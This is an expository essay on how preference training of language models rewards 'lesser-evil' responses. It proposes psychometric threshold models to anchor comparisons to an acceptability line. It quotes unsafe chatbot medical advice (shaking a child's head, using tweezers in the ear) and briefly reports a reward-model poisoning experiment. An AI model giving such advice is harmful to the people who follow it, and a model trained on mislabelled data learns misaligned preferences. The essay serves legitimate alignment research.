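# Anchoring comparative preference judgments to an absolute line of acceptability

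## Comparisons, ratings and preference training

Developers tune language models partly on comparative judgments, in which someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Suppose the choice is between two real responses to a parent's question about how to get playdough out of a child's ear. OpenAI's GPT-4o advised gently shaking the child's head with the ear facing down, and Meta's Llama advised pulling the playdough out with tweezers. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) collected these responses in late 2024 for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* and call both dangerous. Shaking can injure the head or neck, and in an infant it can damage the brain. Tweezers can perforate the eardrum.

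The physicians in that study judged each response on its own. If a developer instead paid an annotator to compare the two responses and pick one, the annotator would probably pick the tweezers advice, since a torn eardrum is the smaller injury. The training data would then label that advice "chosen".

The pick is correct as a comparison, but no parent should receive either answer. The pick doesn't show where the answers fall relative to the acceptability line, the point on a quality scale that separates what is good enough from what is not. A response that wins its comparison but falls below that line is a lesser-evil response. Researchers in psychometrics, market research and health economics faced the same problem long before language models existed. They address it with an anchor, which is an extra judgment, item or assumption that fixes the acceptability line on a scale built from comparisons.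 The question for language model developers is whether an anchor would stop training from rewarding lesser-evil responses.

How often a pair contains no acceptable response depends heavily on the subject. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots. The reviewing physician accepted all four answers to 80 of the questions and rejected all four answers to nine, so any pair drawn from those nine sets would have lacked an acceptable answer. (The standard was what a board-certified physician would write, so some of the rejected answers were merely incomplete.) In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians grade the answers of 13 language models on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative grade marks a clinically meaningful failure. Of 1,226 answers about electrocardiograms, 89.9% failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If these answers were paired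 at random, about four pairs in five would contain no acceptable answer. Bad advice also occurs outside test questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) reports incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of 128 high-risk conversations that real users in four countries had with ChatGPT.

### Why people compare instead of rating

The obvious remedy would be to have the annotator grade each answer separately, but psychologists have distrusted such grades for about a century. Louis L. Thurstone explains why in *The Measurement of Value*, using the example of handwriting. A person asked how good one specimen is must put a degree of excellence into words, but people "vary tremendously in their use of superlatives", so one judge's "superb" may be another's "decent". If both judges instead see two specimens and say which is better, these differences no longer matter. Numerical scores have the same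 problem because, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for the grading of chatbot conversations, they require the judge to hold a constant standard from one item to the next. Choosing between two items does not require this.

The best test of this claim has the same people both rate and compare the same things. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three genres. The experts rated paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs on those qualities. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre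 and quality. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, which might by itself have made the rankings more consistent, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight annotators of image captions also agreed more on comparisons than on direct ratings.

Agreement between raters is only a limited reason to use comparisons, because people can agree on which answer is better while attending to the wrong thing. In a subset of 5,168 medical comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues checked each clinician's pick against the same clinician's grades. Clinicians picked the more harmful answer in only 4.0% of cases, but in 19.8% their pick had no advantage on any safety-related criterion. The length, clarity and completeness of the answers predicted the picks slightly better than accuracy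 and harmlessness did.

Ratings and comparisons may not measure the same quality, in which case an anchor taken from ratings could fit poorly on a scale built from comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, in one round singly and in another side by side. The two sets of scores disagreed about the better response in 58% of 500 comparisons, a large discrepancy given that both rounds used numerical scores. The proposed explanation is that annotators notice different attributes when they see two responses together.

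Developers have still mostly settled for comparisons. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), they usually train on rankings and keep any ratings they collect as supplementary information.

### Two models that turn comparisons into scores

A pile of comparisons becomes useful for measurement once a statistical model converts it into a score for each item. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supplied such a model in 1927. Each item evokes an impression of quality in the judge, and the impression fluctuates: the same specimen looks a little better on one occasion than on another. In a Thurstonian model these impressions follow a normal distribution, with a mean S (the item's score) and a standard deviation σ, and the judge prefers whichever item makes the higher impression at that moment. The further apart the two means lie, the more lopsided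 the judgments will be. The law turns this round and infers the distance from the lopsidedness:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two impressions, and x₁₂ is the observed proportion of judgments in favour of item 1, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. In the simplest version, which Thurstone calls Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and all equally variable. With their common standard deviation as the unit of measurement, the formula shrinks to

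S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

Suppose 75 of 100 judgments favour specimen 1. Three quarters of the area under a normal curve lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so x₁₂ is 0.674 and the specimens are 0.95 units apart. This calculation gives the distance between the specimens but not their positions on the scale. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, Thurstone assigns scores by setting one specimen's value to zero.

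The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, does the same work with a different curve. It makes the log-odds that one item beats another equal to the difference of their scores, which amounts to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If 75 of 100 annotators prefer the tweezers answer to the shaking answer in the playdough example, the odds are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the tweezers answer scores 1.10 more. With a score difference of 2, the better item wins about 88% of the time. The figures 0.95 and 1.10 describe the same split of votes in different units, and in practice the two models tend to rank items alike.

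Market researchers often gather comparisons more efficiently with best-worst scaling (also called MaxDiff), in which people pick the best and the worst item from each of several small sets.

### Preference training, step by step

Preference training treats the language model being trained, called the policy, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, with some responses more likely than others. The developer starts by giving a prompt to the policy, or to a closely related model, and sampling two or more responses.

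Next, a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, compares the responses. Annotators sometimes mark how strongly they prefer one response, and Lambert mentions early work with an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to one chosen and one rejected response before training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) instructs an AI judge to choose the more harmful of two responses, with no option to answer that both are harmful or that neither is.

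The developer then uses these pairs to train a reward model, a model that scores a language model's responses. It is usually a language model in which a single numerical output replaces the machinery for predicting words. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give the standard training objective, which comes straight from the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

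loss = log(1 + e^−d)

The loss is 0.29 when the chosen response's score leads by 1.10, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart. Because the loss depends only on the lead, it stays the same if both scores rise or fall by the same amount.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A score counts as high relative to a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward to get the response's advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

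Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. It keeps the loss above but computes d from the policy's probabilities. As Puri and Prakash write it, a response's implicit reward is β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the policy's current probability of response y given prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, typically the policy before training, and β is a constant (0.1 in their experiments). DPO sets d to the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. It thus rewards a widening gap between the two, whether the chosen response gains probability or the rejected one loses it faster.

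Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a method for the reinforcement-learning step. Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and use the prediction as the baseline. GRPO does without a critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, typically between 4 and 16 according to Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline:

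advantage of response i = reward of response i − mean reward of the group

Implementations often also divide the difference between a response's reward and the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which leaves its sign unchanged. Training therefore reinforces responses above the group mean and suppresses those below it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses this split to separate positive from negative learning. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. *NGRPO* (2025) treats this as a waste, particularly when all the responses are wrong.

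### What "rewarding the lesser evil" can mean

The complaint that preference training rewards the better of two bad responses may be about a label, a score or an update to the policy. These are separate problems, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the others.

Preference datasets label the preferred answer in each comparison "chosen". Lambert points out that a chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. He adds that models can still learn from such data. That seems right, since a preference for the tweezers over the shaking does carry true information about relative harm. The label becomes a problem when a later step treats "chosen" as "good". For instance, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would teach the tweezers advice as a model answer. Puri and Prakash show that bad labels in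 one field can affect a reward model's scores in others. They trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of harmful and sound advice from a single field, with the harmful advice marked as chosen. Before this training, the model had never scored the harmful answer higher in their test pairs from seven other fields, but afterwards it did so in at least 86% of them. Their result doesn't automatically apply to lesser-evil pairs, where the chosen answer really is the better one, because their labels ranked harmful advice above sound advice. Some datasets don't force annotators to choose. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, could mark that neither response was valid.

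The score can be misleading even when every label is a fair comparison. If 75% of annotators prefer the tweezers to the shaking, scores of 3.10 and 2.00 fit the votes as well as scores of −4.00 and −5.10, because both pairs differ by 1.10. A positive score from an ordinary reward model therefore doesn't show that a response is acceptable, and a developer who releases every response that scores above zero is using an arbitrary cutoff. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes a reward model in which zero represents the labeller's option to reject every response on offer.

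The training update can make a lesser-evil response more common even when the reward scale has a meaningful zero. Garg and colleagues consider rewards for which any negative value means failure. If four responses to one prompt receive −4, −3, −3 and −2, all of them fail, but the group mean is −3, so GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +1 and makes it more likely. This happens whenever a failed response is "less bad" than its group's average, which Garg and colleagues expect to be common early in training and on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. In a group with rewards of −3, −2, 2 and 3, the mean is 0, so the same response gets an advantage of −2 and training makes it less likely. An acceptability line at zero would mark the response as unacceptable in both groups, but GRPO's baseline doesn't take that line into account.

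## Why comparisons cannot show whether anything is acceptable

An acceptability line at zero has to come from somewhere other than the comparisons. The proof is short. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A beats B depends only on s(A) − s(B). If a constant c is added to every score,

(s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) = s(A) − s(B)

and so every comparison probability stays the same. The constant cancels in Thurstonian models too. Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, extends the argument to rankings of any number of items, since a ranking is only a bundle of pairwise comparisons. Psychometricians say that such data leave the scale origin, the zero of the scale, unidentified: even unlimited data would not pin it down.

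Someone who compares two answers presumably has a view on whether each is any good, but a forced choice does not record that view. Brown describes a model, published by the psychometrician David Andrich in 1989, that explains how it is lost. In the model, the judge first privately accepts or rejects each item. If the judge accepts one and rejects the other, the judge chooses the accepted one. If the judge accepts both or rejects both, the task doesn't allow either response, so the judge reconsiders until exactly one item is accepted.

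Suppose judges would accept the tweezers answer 3% of the time and the shaking answer 1% of the time. The chance of accepting only the tweezers answer is 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0297, and the chance of accepting only the shaking answer is 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097, so the tweezers answer wins about 75% of forced choices. Two good answers to another question, which judges would accept 99% and 97% of the time, give the same split. The chance of accepting only the better one is 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297, and the chance of accepting only the other is 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097. With logistic acceptance probabilities, Andrich's model reduces exactly to the Bradley-Terry model.

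Analysts need a zero point to report scores, and they usually choose one by convention. *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* (Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, 2005) analysed students' pairwise preferences among seven compact cars, with the Volkswagen Polo's average score fixed at 0. Five of the other six cars then had negative average scores, down to −1.44 for the Citroën AX. Fixing the Citroën at 0 instead would have left no car with a negative score, so the signs of the scores don't show whether the students liked all seven cars or none of them.

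A zero can also have a real meaning. *Modeling Subjective Health Outcomes*, a 2008 editorial on measuring health, describes fixing "death" at 0 and "perfect health" at 1. This anchors the scale, but the anchor's meaning comes from the researchers' assumptions about death and perfect health, not from the rankings.

### A separate constant for each prompt and each person

Preference data for language models leave even more undetermined, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. No comparison then links the scores on one prompt to the scores on another, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the tweezers answer scores 1.10 and the shaking answer 0. Two good answers to a question about laundry also split the annotators 75 to 25, so they also score 1.10 and 0. The tweezers answer then outscores a good laundry answer. Adding 5 to both laundry scores would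 correct this, but subtracting 5 would fit the annotators' votes equally well.

In practice a single network scores the responses to every prompt, and what it learns about quality on one prompt may carry over to others. But the training loss doesn't depend on the offset between two prompts' scores, so a developer has no reason to trust that offset.

In the derivation of DPO in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024), the reward that corresponds to a policy is the implicit reward plus β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the policy's probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Because Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels out of each comparison, and DPO never has to compute it. The remaining implicit reward is positive whenever training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, whether or not the response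 is acceptable.

Survey researchers face the same problem, with respondents in place of prompts. In *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, Lattery (2010) imagines two respondents, Brad and Angelina, who rank a list of attributes in the same order. They answer every best-worst question the same way, so they get the same scores, within error. But every attribute is important to Angelina, and none is important to Brad. If zero marked the threshold of importance, all her scores would be above it and all his would be below it.

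*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) examines how this affects the study of differences between people. A researcher can learn from comparisons that Brad and Angelina order the attributes alike, but not that they differ in how much they care about them. Comparisons also can't determine how people's likings for different items are correlated. Suppose each person's liking for an item is the sum of a specific taste for that item and a general enthusiasm that raises or lowers their liking for every item by the same amount. The general enthusiasm cancels out whenever the person compares two items, so the comparisons look the same whether or not it varies between people. But if it varies a lot, people who like one item will tend to like the others as well, and if it doesn't vary, this tendency disappears. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt therefore warn that even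 when a model with independent preferences fits the data well, a researcher can't conclude that the preferences are independent without additional data about the origin.

Böckenholt's 2004 article also presents methods for recovering the origin and tests them by comparing nested models, in which the simpler model is a special case of the more general one. The general approach is to extend the task beyond ordinary comparisons. For example, *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* (Böckenholt, 2006) cites Thurstone and Lyle Jones, who noted in 1957 that the origin can be recovered if people also compare bundles of two options.

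### More comparisons and finer labels

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. With enough annotators, a developer could establish that the tweezers answer wins exactly 75% of the time, and so leads by 1.10, but adding the same constant to every score would still leave that lead unchanged. Comparing more responses doesn't help either. A third answer that beats the tweezers answer 95% of the time may be good advice, or it may only cause a smaller injury.

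Finer labels such as "much better" still describe only the gap between two answers, so they can't show whether either one is acceptable. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* models graded responses like these as depending on one item's utility minus the other's, so a constant added to both cancels. An annotator could truthfully call the tweezers answer much better than the shaking answer, since brain damage is far worse than a torn eardrum.

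Some psychologists ask people to compare differences, such as whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* lists the advantages of this difference scaling over Thurstone's method. It works with the judgments of a single person, and it can place items that nobody would ever confuse, which a Thurstonian model cannot do because it infers distances from inconsistent judgments. But difference scaling still cannot locate the origin of the scale, because adding the same constant to every item's value leaves both gaps unchanged.

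### Ties

Many annotation interfaces let people declare a tie, and it is natural to read a tie between two bad answers as a refusal to endorse either. The standard way to model ties suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues apply to reward modelling a version of the Bradley-Terry model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967. Writing d for s(A) − s(B), the probabilities are

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + θe^−d)

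P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / ((1 + θe^−d)(1 + θe^d))

The parameter θ is at least 1 and sets how readily people declare ties. At θ = 1, ties never occur and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. The first formula is the ordinary one with log θ subtracted from A's lead, so the judge chooses A only when A looks better than B by more than the threshold log θ.

These formulas depend only on the difference d, so two excellent answers tie as often as two terrible ones with the same gap between them. With θ = 2, two responses with equal scores tie one time in three, whether both score +5 or both score −5. If one leads by 1.10, they tie 26% of the time at any level. Liu and colleagues found a near-tie in Anthropic's preference data between two replies to someone who wants an outdoor running routine. One asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program.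 Both are fine, but two equally dangerous replies about a child's ear would produce the same label.

An acceptability threshold applies to each response's own score, so the judge accepts A if s(A) exceeds some value, regardless of B. Some Thurstonian models include such a threshold. Annotators also give information about absolute quality when they mark that neither response is valid, as HelpSteer3-Preference allowed. A tie doesn't provide this information unless the developer knows from other evidence that people declare ties at different rates for good and bad pairs.

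Ties are still worth recording, although they improve only the estimate of d. Annotators who must choose between responses that look equal to them presumably pick at random, which shrinks the estimated distances. With θ = 2, forced choices would reduce a true lead of 1.10 to an estimated 0.99. Liu and colleagues report that models trained with the tie version outperformed models trained with the ordinary version, though AI models rather than people had labelled the ties in their data.

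### Why personality questionnaires can have an origin

Brown's result on forced-choice questionnaires seems to contradict the argument above. In these questionnaires, people pick which of several statements describes them best, such as one about usually feeling calm or one about liking to plan ahead. Classical scoring placed each person's traits only in relation to that person's own average, so employers and researchers couldn't properly compare one person with another. Brown shows that newer statistical models generally do identify the scale origin, even though every answer is a comparison.

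The origin in question belongs to the traits of the people and not to the statements. In the simplest of the models, the appeal of statement i to a person is

appeal = μᵢ + λᵢη + random error

Here η is the person's level of a trait such as orderliness, μᵢ is the statement's average appeal, and λᵢ, the loading, is how strongly the trait affects it. When the person chooses between two statements about the same trait, the systematic part of the difference is

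(μ₁ − μ₂) + (λ₁ − λ₂)η

If "I keep my paperwork in order" has a loading of 1 and "My paperwork is always in disarray" has a loading of −1, the difference contains 2η, so orderly people tend to choose the first statement and disorderly people the second. The choice provides information about the person's absolute level of orderliness because that level affects the two statements in opposite directions.

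This requires the loadings to differ. If both statements had a loading of 1, η would cancel and the choice would provide no information about the person. Questionnaires that measure several traits need a similar condition. Brown's example has three blocks of three statements, one for each of three traits. If the loadings are equal within every block, raising all three of a person's traits by the same amount changes none of the differences, so the choices again cannot determine the origin. With suitably unequal loadings, any such shift changes at least one difference.

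Even when these conditions hold, adding a constant to the appeal of every statement leaves all the choices unchanged. Brown repeats Böckenholt's proof of this and notes that this doesn't matter here, because the questionnaire is meant to measure people. The models don't even estimate the average appeal of individual statements.

In preference training, the responses take the place of the statements, so their level, which the developer wants to know, stays unidentified. The developer could instead treat a response as the "person" and ask annotators which statement describes it better: "A parent could safely follow this advice" or "This advice could injure a child". The answers would give information about the response's level, but only because the question is about one response rather than a comparison of two, and its wording contains the acceptability line.

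### Choosing the best policy from rankings

Comparisons have another limitation that is easy to confuse with the missing origin. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that ordinal data, which record only which response is better, can lead training to a policy far worse than the best one available. The paper treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of "circuits", or ways of answering, and later training as learning which prompts to send to which circuit. There are far more prompts than circuits or internal representations, so the model can't send every prompt to the circuit that suits it best. The result holds even if the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons between every two circuits on every prompt.

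A small case conveys the problem. Suppose a model cannot tell three prompts apart and has to use one way of answering for all of them. These utilities fit the example that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi construct:

| Way of answering | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total, but A beats C on two of the three prompts. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 4, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training selects A. A's two wins over C are narrow and its one loss is large, but the comparisons record only which one won each time, not by how much.

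The general theorem holds for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only such comparisons. In each case, there is some objective for which the trained model's average utility falls short of the best attainable by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of circuits. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that developers often meet such an objective. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that reasoning tasks come close to the worst case because a cautious habit such as backtracking resembles C, in that it helps across many problems but is tedious on any single easy one. They took 50 questions, paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This supports the claim that annotation can penalise backtracking,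 but the experiment didn't include training a model on these preferences.

The missing origin doesn't affect the choice between A and C. Adding 10 to every utility in one column of the table raises all three totals by 10, and C still leads A by 0.3. The developer lacks the sizes of the gaps. Real comparisons sometimes provide them, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry model infers distances from annotators' disagreement. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi reply that nobody can verify whether disagreement tracks the size of the gap. They also prove a second theorem for a variant in which A wins with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is utility itself. The noise does carry information in this variant, but the shortfall can be even larger. Multiplying all the utilities for one prompt by the same number changes no comparison, so the data can't show which prompts have more at stake. This unknown multiplier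 is similar to the constant that differs from prompt to prompt, and the proof uses cases in which some prompts are inherently harder than others.

Only some of the proposed workarounds would help set the origin. Developers could tell annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, but two failures would still tie just as two successes do. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi expect this approach to work only where something like a pass-or-fail notion of success is enough. The more promising option is to add a small amount of cardinal data, meaning judgments that include a magnitude. In voting theory, a number of such judgments proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of alternatives is enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest that annotators could either state how large a preference is or flag especially poor responses. Stating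 that the tweezers answer is better by 1.10 would supply the missing gap but leave the origin undetermined. Flagging the tweezers answer as especially poor would also give information about the origin, because the annotator would be judging it against a standard instead of against the shaking answer.

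## Thurstonian models with an acceptability threshold

A Thurstonian model can describe judgments against a standard on the same scale as comparisons by giving the standard a position of its own, the threshold t. Each item's impression has a mean, written here as m, and a standard deviation s. The judge accepts the item when the impression exceeds the threshold, so

P(judge accepts the item) = Φ((m − t) / s)

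Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve's area that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. If the same impressions also drive comparisons, Thurstone's Case V, rearranged, gives

P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / (√2 · s))

The √2 appears because two fluctuating impressions enter a comparison and only one enters an acceptability judgment.

Suppose s is 1, the threshold is 1, and responses A and B have means of 0.5 and −0.2. A wins Φ(0.7/1.414), or about 69%, of the comparisons. But judges accept A only Φ(−0.5), or about 31%, of the time and B about 12%, so A is a lesser-evil response. If the threshold were −1, judges would accept A 93% of the time and B 79%, and A would still win 69% of the comparisons.

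Adding a constant to both means and to the threshold changes none of these probabilities. The analyst can therefore set the threshold to zero, which shifts the means to −0.5 and −1.2. A negative mean then indicates that judges reject the response more often than they accept it.

### Fitting both kinds of judgment together

To estimate the means, the analyst looks for the values that make all the observed judgments most probable. Let w(i,j) be the number of comparisons in which item i beat item j, and let a(i) and r(i) be the numbers of judgments that accepted and rejected item i. The joint log-likelihood is

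log L = Σ w(i,j) · log Φ((m(i) − m(j)) / (√2 · s)) + Σ [a(i) · log Φ((m(i) − t) / s) + r(i) · log Φ((t − m(i)) / s)]

The first sum covers the comparisons and the second covers the acceptability judgments. Setting s to 1 fixes the unit and setting t to 0 fixes the origin.

Acceptability judgments could in principle be enough by themselves, since acceptance rates of 31% and 12% imply means of about −0.5 and −1.2, but they are informative mainly about responses near the threshold. A hundred judgments of response A would locate it relative to the threshold with a standard error of about 0.13. For a response that judges accept 1% of the time, the standard error would be about 0.37, and if all hundred judges rejected it, we would know only that it lies well below the threshold. Comparisons with less bad responses can show how far below. But comparisons can't do this across prompts, so each prompt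 needs some acceptability judgments of its own, unless a reward model can infer the threshold from other prompts.

Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, used a joint likelihood of this kind to merge four image datasets totaling more than 4,000 images. Their absolute judgments were numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. They assumed that a rating x corresponds to the point a·x + b on the comparison scale. For each dataset, they estimated a, b and a third constant for how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons. If a rating of 3 meant "acceptable", the acceptability line would lie at 3a + b. The noise constant is a useful precaution for yes-or-no answers too, because judges may be more or less consistent when they see one response than when they see two.

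A few well-chosen ratings can also serve as anchors. For a study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues picked three to six paintings per combination of genre and quality, favouring those on which the experts' ratings agreed most. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a penalty for moving these paintings away from their average ratings, and set zero at a rating of 3, the middle of the scale. Anchoring barely changed the order of the paintings (the rank correlation with the unanchored version was 0.997), but it moved the scores by an average of 0.435 points on the five-point scale. Two estimation methods also agreed more closely with each other when anchored, but both used the same anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the anchors were in the right place. The experts spent about 7 hours on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons.

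Data can contradict the joint model because comparisons and acceptability judgments each determine the distances between items. If judges accepted A more often than B but preferred B in most comparisons, no choice of means would fit both results. With only two items and a free noise constant, almost any other pattern would fit, so a real test needs at least three items and preferably many more.

The likelihood above also treats every judgment as independent. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a 2012 review, this assumption is doubtful when each person makes many comparisons, because one person's judgments tend to be related. The review describes Thurstonian models that allow for this dependence. Ignoring the dependence typically makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

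### From sorted categories to the Rasch model

The threshold comes from an older technique, the method of successive intervals, whose basic rationale Thurstone outlined in his work on educational tests. Judges sort items into categories ordered from worst to best. The analyst treats the boundaries between categories as points on the scale and estimates them from the data, so the categories can have unequal widths. Adams and Messick (1957) set out the model in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*. In this model, the proportion of judgments that place an item below a boundary equals the area under the item's normal curve up to that boundary. An acceptability judgment is the special case with two categories and one boundary.

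The psychologist S. S. Stevens complained that inferring distances from an assumed normal curve "smacks of a kind of magic". Adams and Messick replied that data can refute the assumption. To test it, the analyst converts each item's proportions into standard deviations of the normal curve, one value per boundary, and plots one item's values against another's. If the model holds, the points lie on a straight line.

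This test doesn't work for a yes-or-no question, which has only one boundary. Each boundary gives one point, and any two points lie on a line, so the test needs at least three boundaries. A yes-or-no question also can't show whether judges disagree more about one item than another, which is why the formula above uses the same s for every item. A developer could avoid both problems by asking annotators to sort responses into four categories, such as dangerous, inadequate, adequate and good, with the acceptability line between inadequate and adequate.

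Warren Torgerson generalised the method by letting the boundaries fluctuate as well, in what became known as the law of categorical judgment. A judge's standard may be stricter at one moment than at another. If the threshold varies independently around t with standard deviation τ, then

P(judge accepts the item) = Φ((m − t) / √(s² + τ²))

With τ = 1, the acceptance rates in the example rise from 31% to 36% for A and from 12% to 20% for B. Variation in the standard moves every acceptance rate towards 50%, which makes responses below the line look more acceptable than they are. When τ equals s, the formula is the same as the comparison formula with the threshold in place of the other item, so accepting a response is equivalent to preferring it to one's own standard.

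In 1978 Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, worked out this connection. He started from a remark of Thurstone's that someone in a generous mood will judge two handwriting specimens both better than usual. Andrich represented the mood by a separate number for each person, which acts like a personal threshold. Like general enthusiasm, it cancels out of comparisons, but it affects every yes-or-no answer. For those answers he used the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Written for acceptability judgments, it is

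P(judge accepts the item) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − t))

After a change of units, this curve differs from the normal one by less than 0.01 everywhere. The odds that a judge accepts an item are therefore e^(m − t). Among judges who accept exactly one of two items, the odds that they accept A and not B are

e^(m(A) − t) / e^(m(B) − t) = e^(m(A) − m(B))

The threshold cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. Andrich welcomed this because it lets researchers scale items without knowing anything about the judges' thresholds. But a developer who wants an acceptability line needs the threshold.

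Andrich supports the equivalence with a study by Wainer, Fairbank and Hough, also from 1978. People from four communities responded directly to items describing events that require life changes, and 51 of the items fitted the Rasch model. Two groups of students then compared five of those items in pairs. The scale values from the two methods matched after an adjustment for origin and unit, and the researchers could place the other 46 items on the same scale. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because this adjustment makes any two items agree and leaves only three to test the claim. The adjustment also differed between the two student groups.

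Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, objected that the equivalence depends on an implicit assumption about the population of judges. He considered this assumption restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice, and argued that it seems to contradict the psychological reasoning Andrich offered in support.

Lesser-evil pairs show why it matters which judges the data come from. In the playdough example, judges accepted the tweezers answer 3% of the time and the shaking answer 1% of the time. Only about 4% of judges would then accept exactly one of the answers, and Andrich's derivation uses only their judgments. The forced choices come almost entirely from judges who reject both. Treating the acceptability judgments and forced choices as equivalent requires assuming that the few judges who accept one of these answers order them the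 same way as everyone else, but those few may be inattentive or misunderstand the risk.

### Judges with different thresholds

A model with one threshold assumes that all judges draw the line in the same place. Zhao and colleagues' experts did not. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on the five-point scale, although each expert could consult reference paintings for every score. (Some of the range may come from the paintings, since each expert rated only one genre.) The natural remedy is to give each judge v a threshold of their own:

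P(judge v accepts the item) = Φ((m − t(v)) / s)

*LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) does the equivalent for video quality ratings. It models a rating as the video's true quality plus the judge's bias plus noise, and fits the ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons jointly.

Suppose a judge rejects nine of ten responses. The model will give this judge a high threshold if other judges accept most of the same ten, and will give the responses low means if the others reject them too. But if nobody else judged these responses, and no comparison connects them to responses that others judged, a strict judge and ten bad responses fit the data equally well. Developers therefore need some overlap in what their annotators see, especially when specialists judge one subject and crowdworkers judge another, because stricter specialists would make the responses in their subject look worse.

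Comparisons help separate strictness from a low opinion of particular responses. A judge who dislikes one response more than others do will tend to choose against it, while a strict judge may make the same choices as a lenient one. But if someone has an equally low opinion of every response, comparisons and acceptability judgments together cannot distinguish this from a high threshold, because only the difference m − t(v) affects the answers. This doesn't matter for predicting what the person will accept, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to correct for unusually strict standards.

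The number of judgments needed to estimate a person's threshold depends on how close the responses are to it. The figures below assume that the means are known and s is 1. After n judgments of responses at the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.25/√n, which is 0.25 for 25 judgments and 0.125 for 100. If the responses lie two standard deviations from the threshold, reaching a standard error of 0.25 takes about 120 judgments. If a person rejects every response, the judgments give only a lower bound on the threshold.

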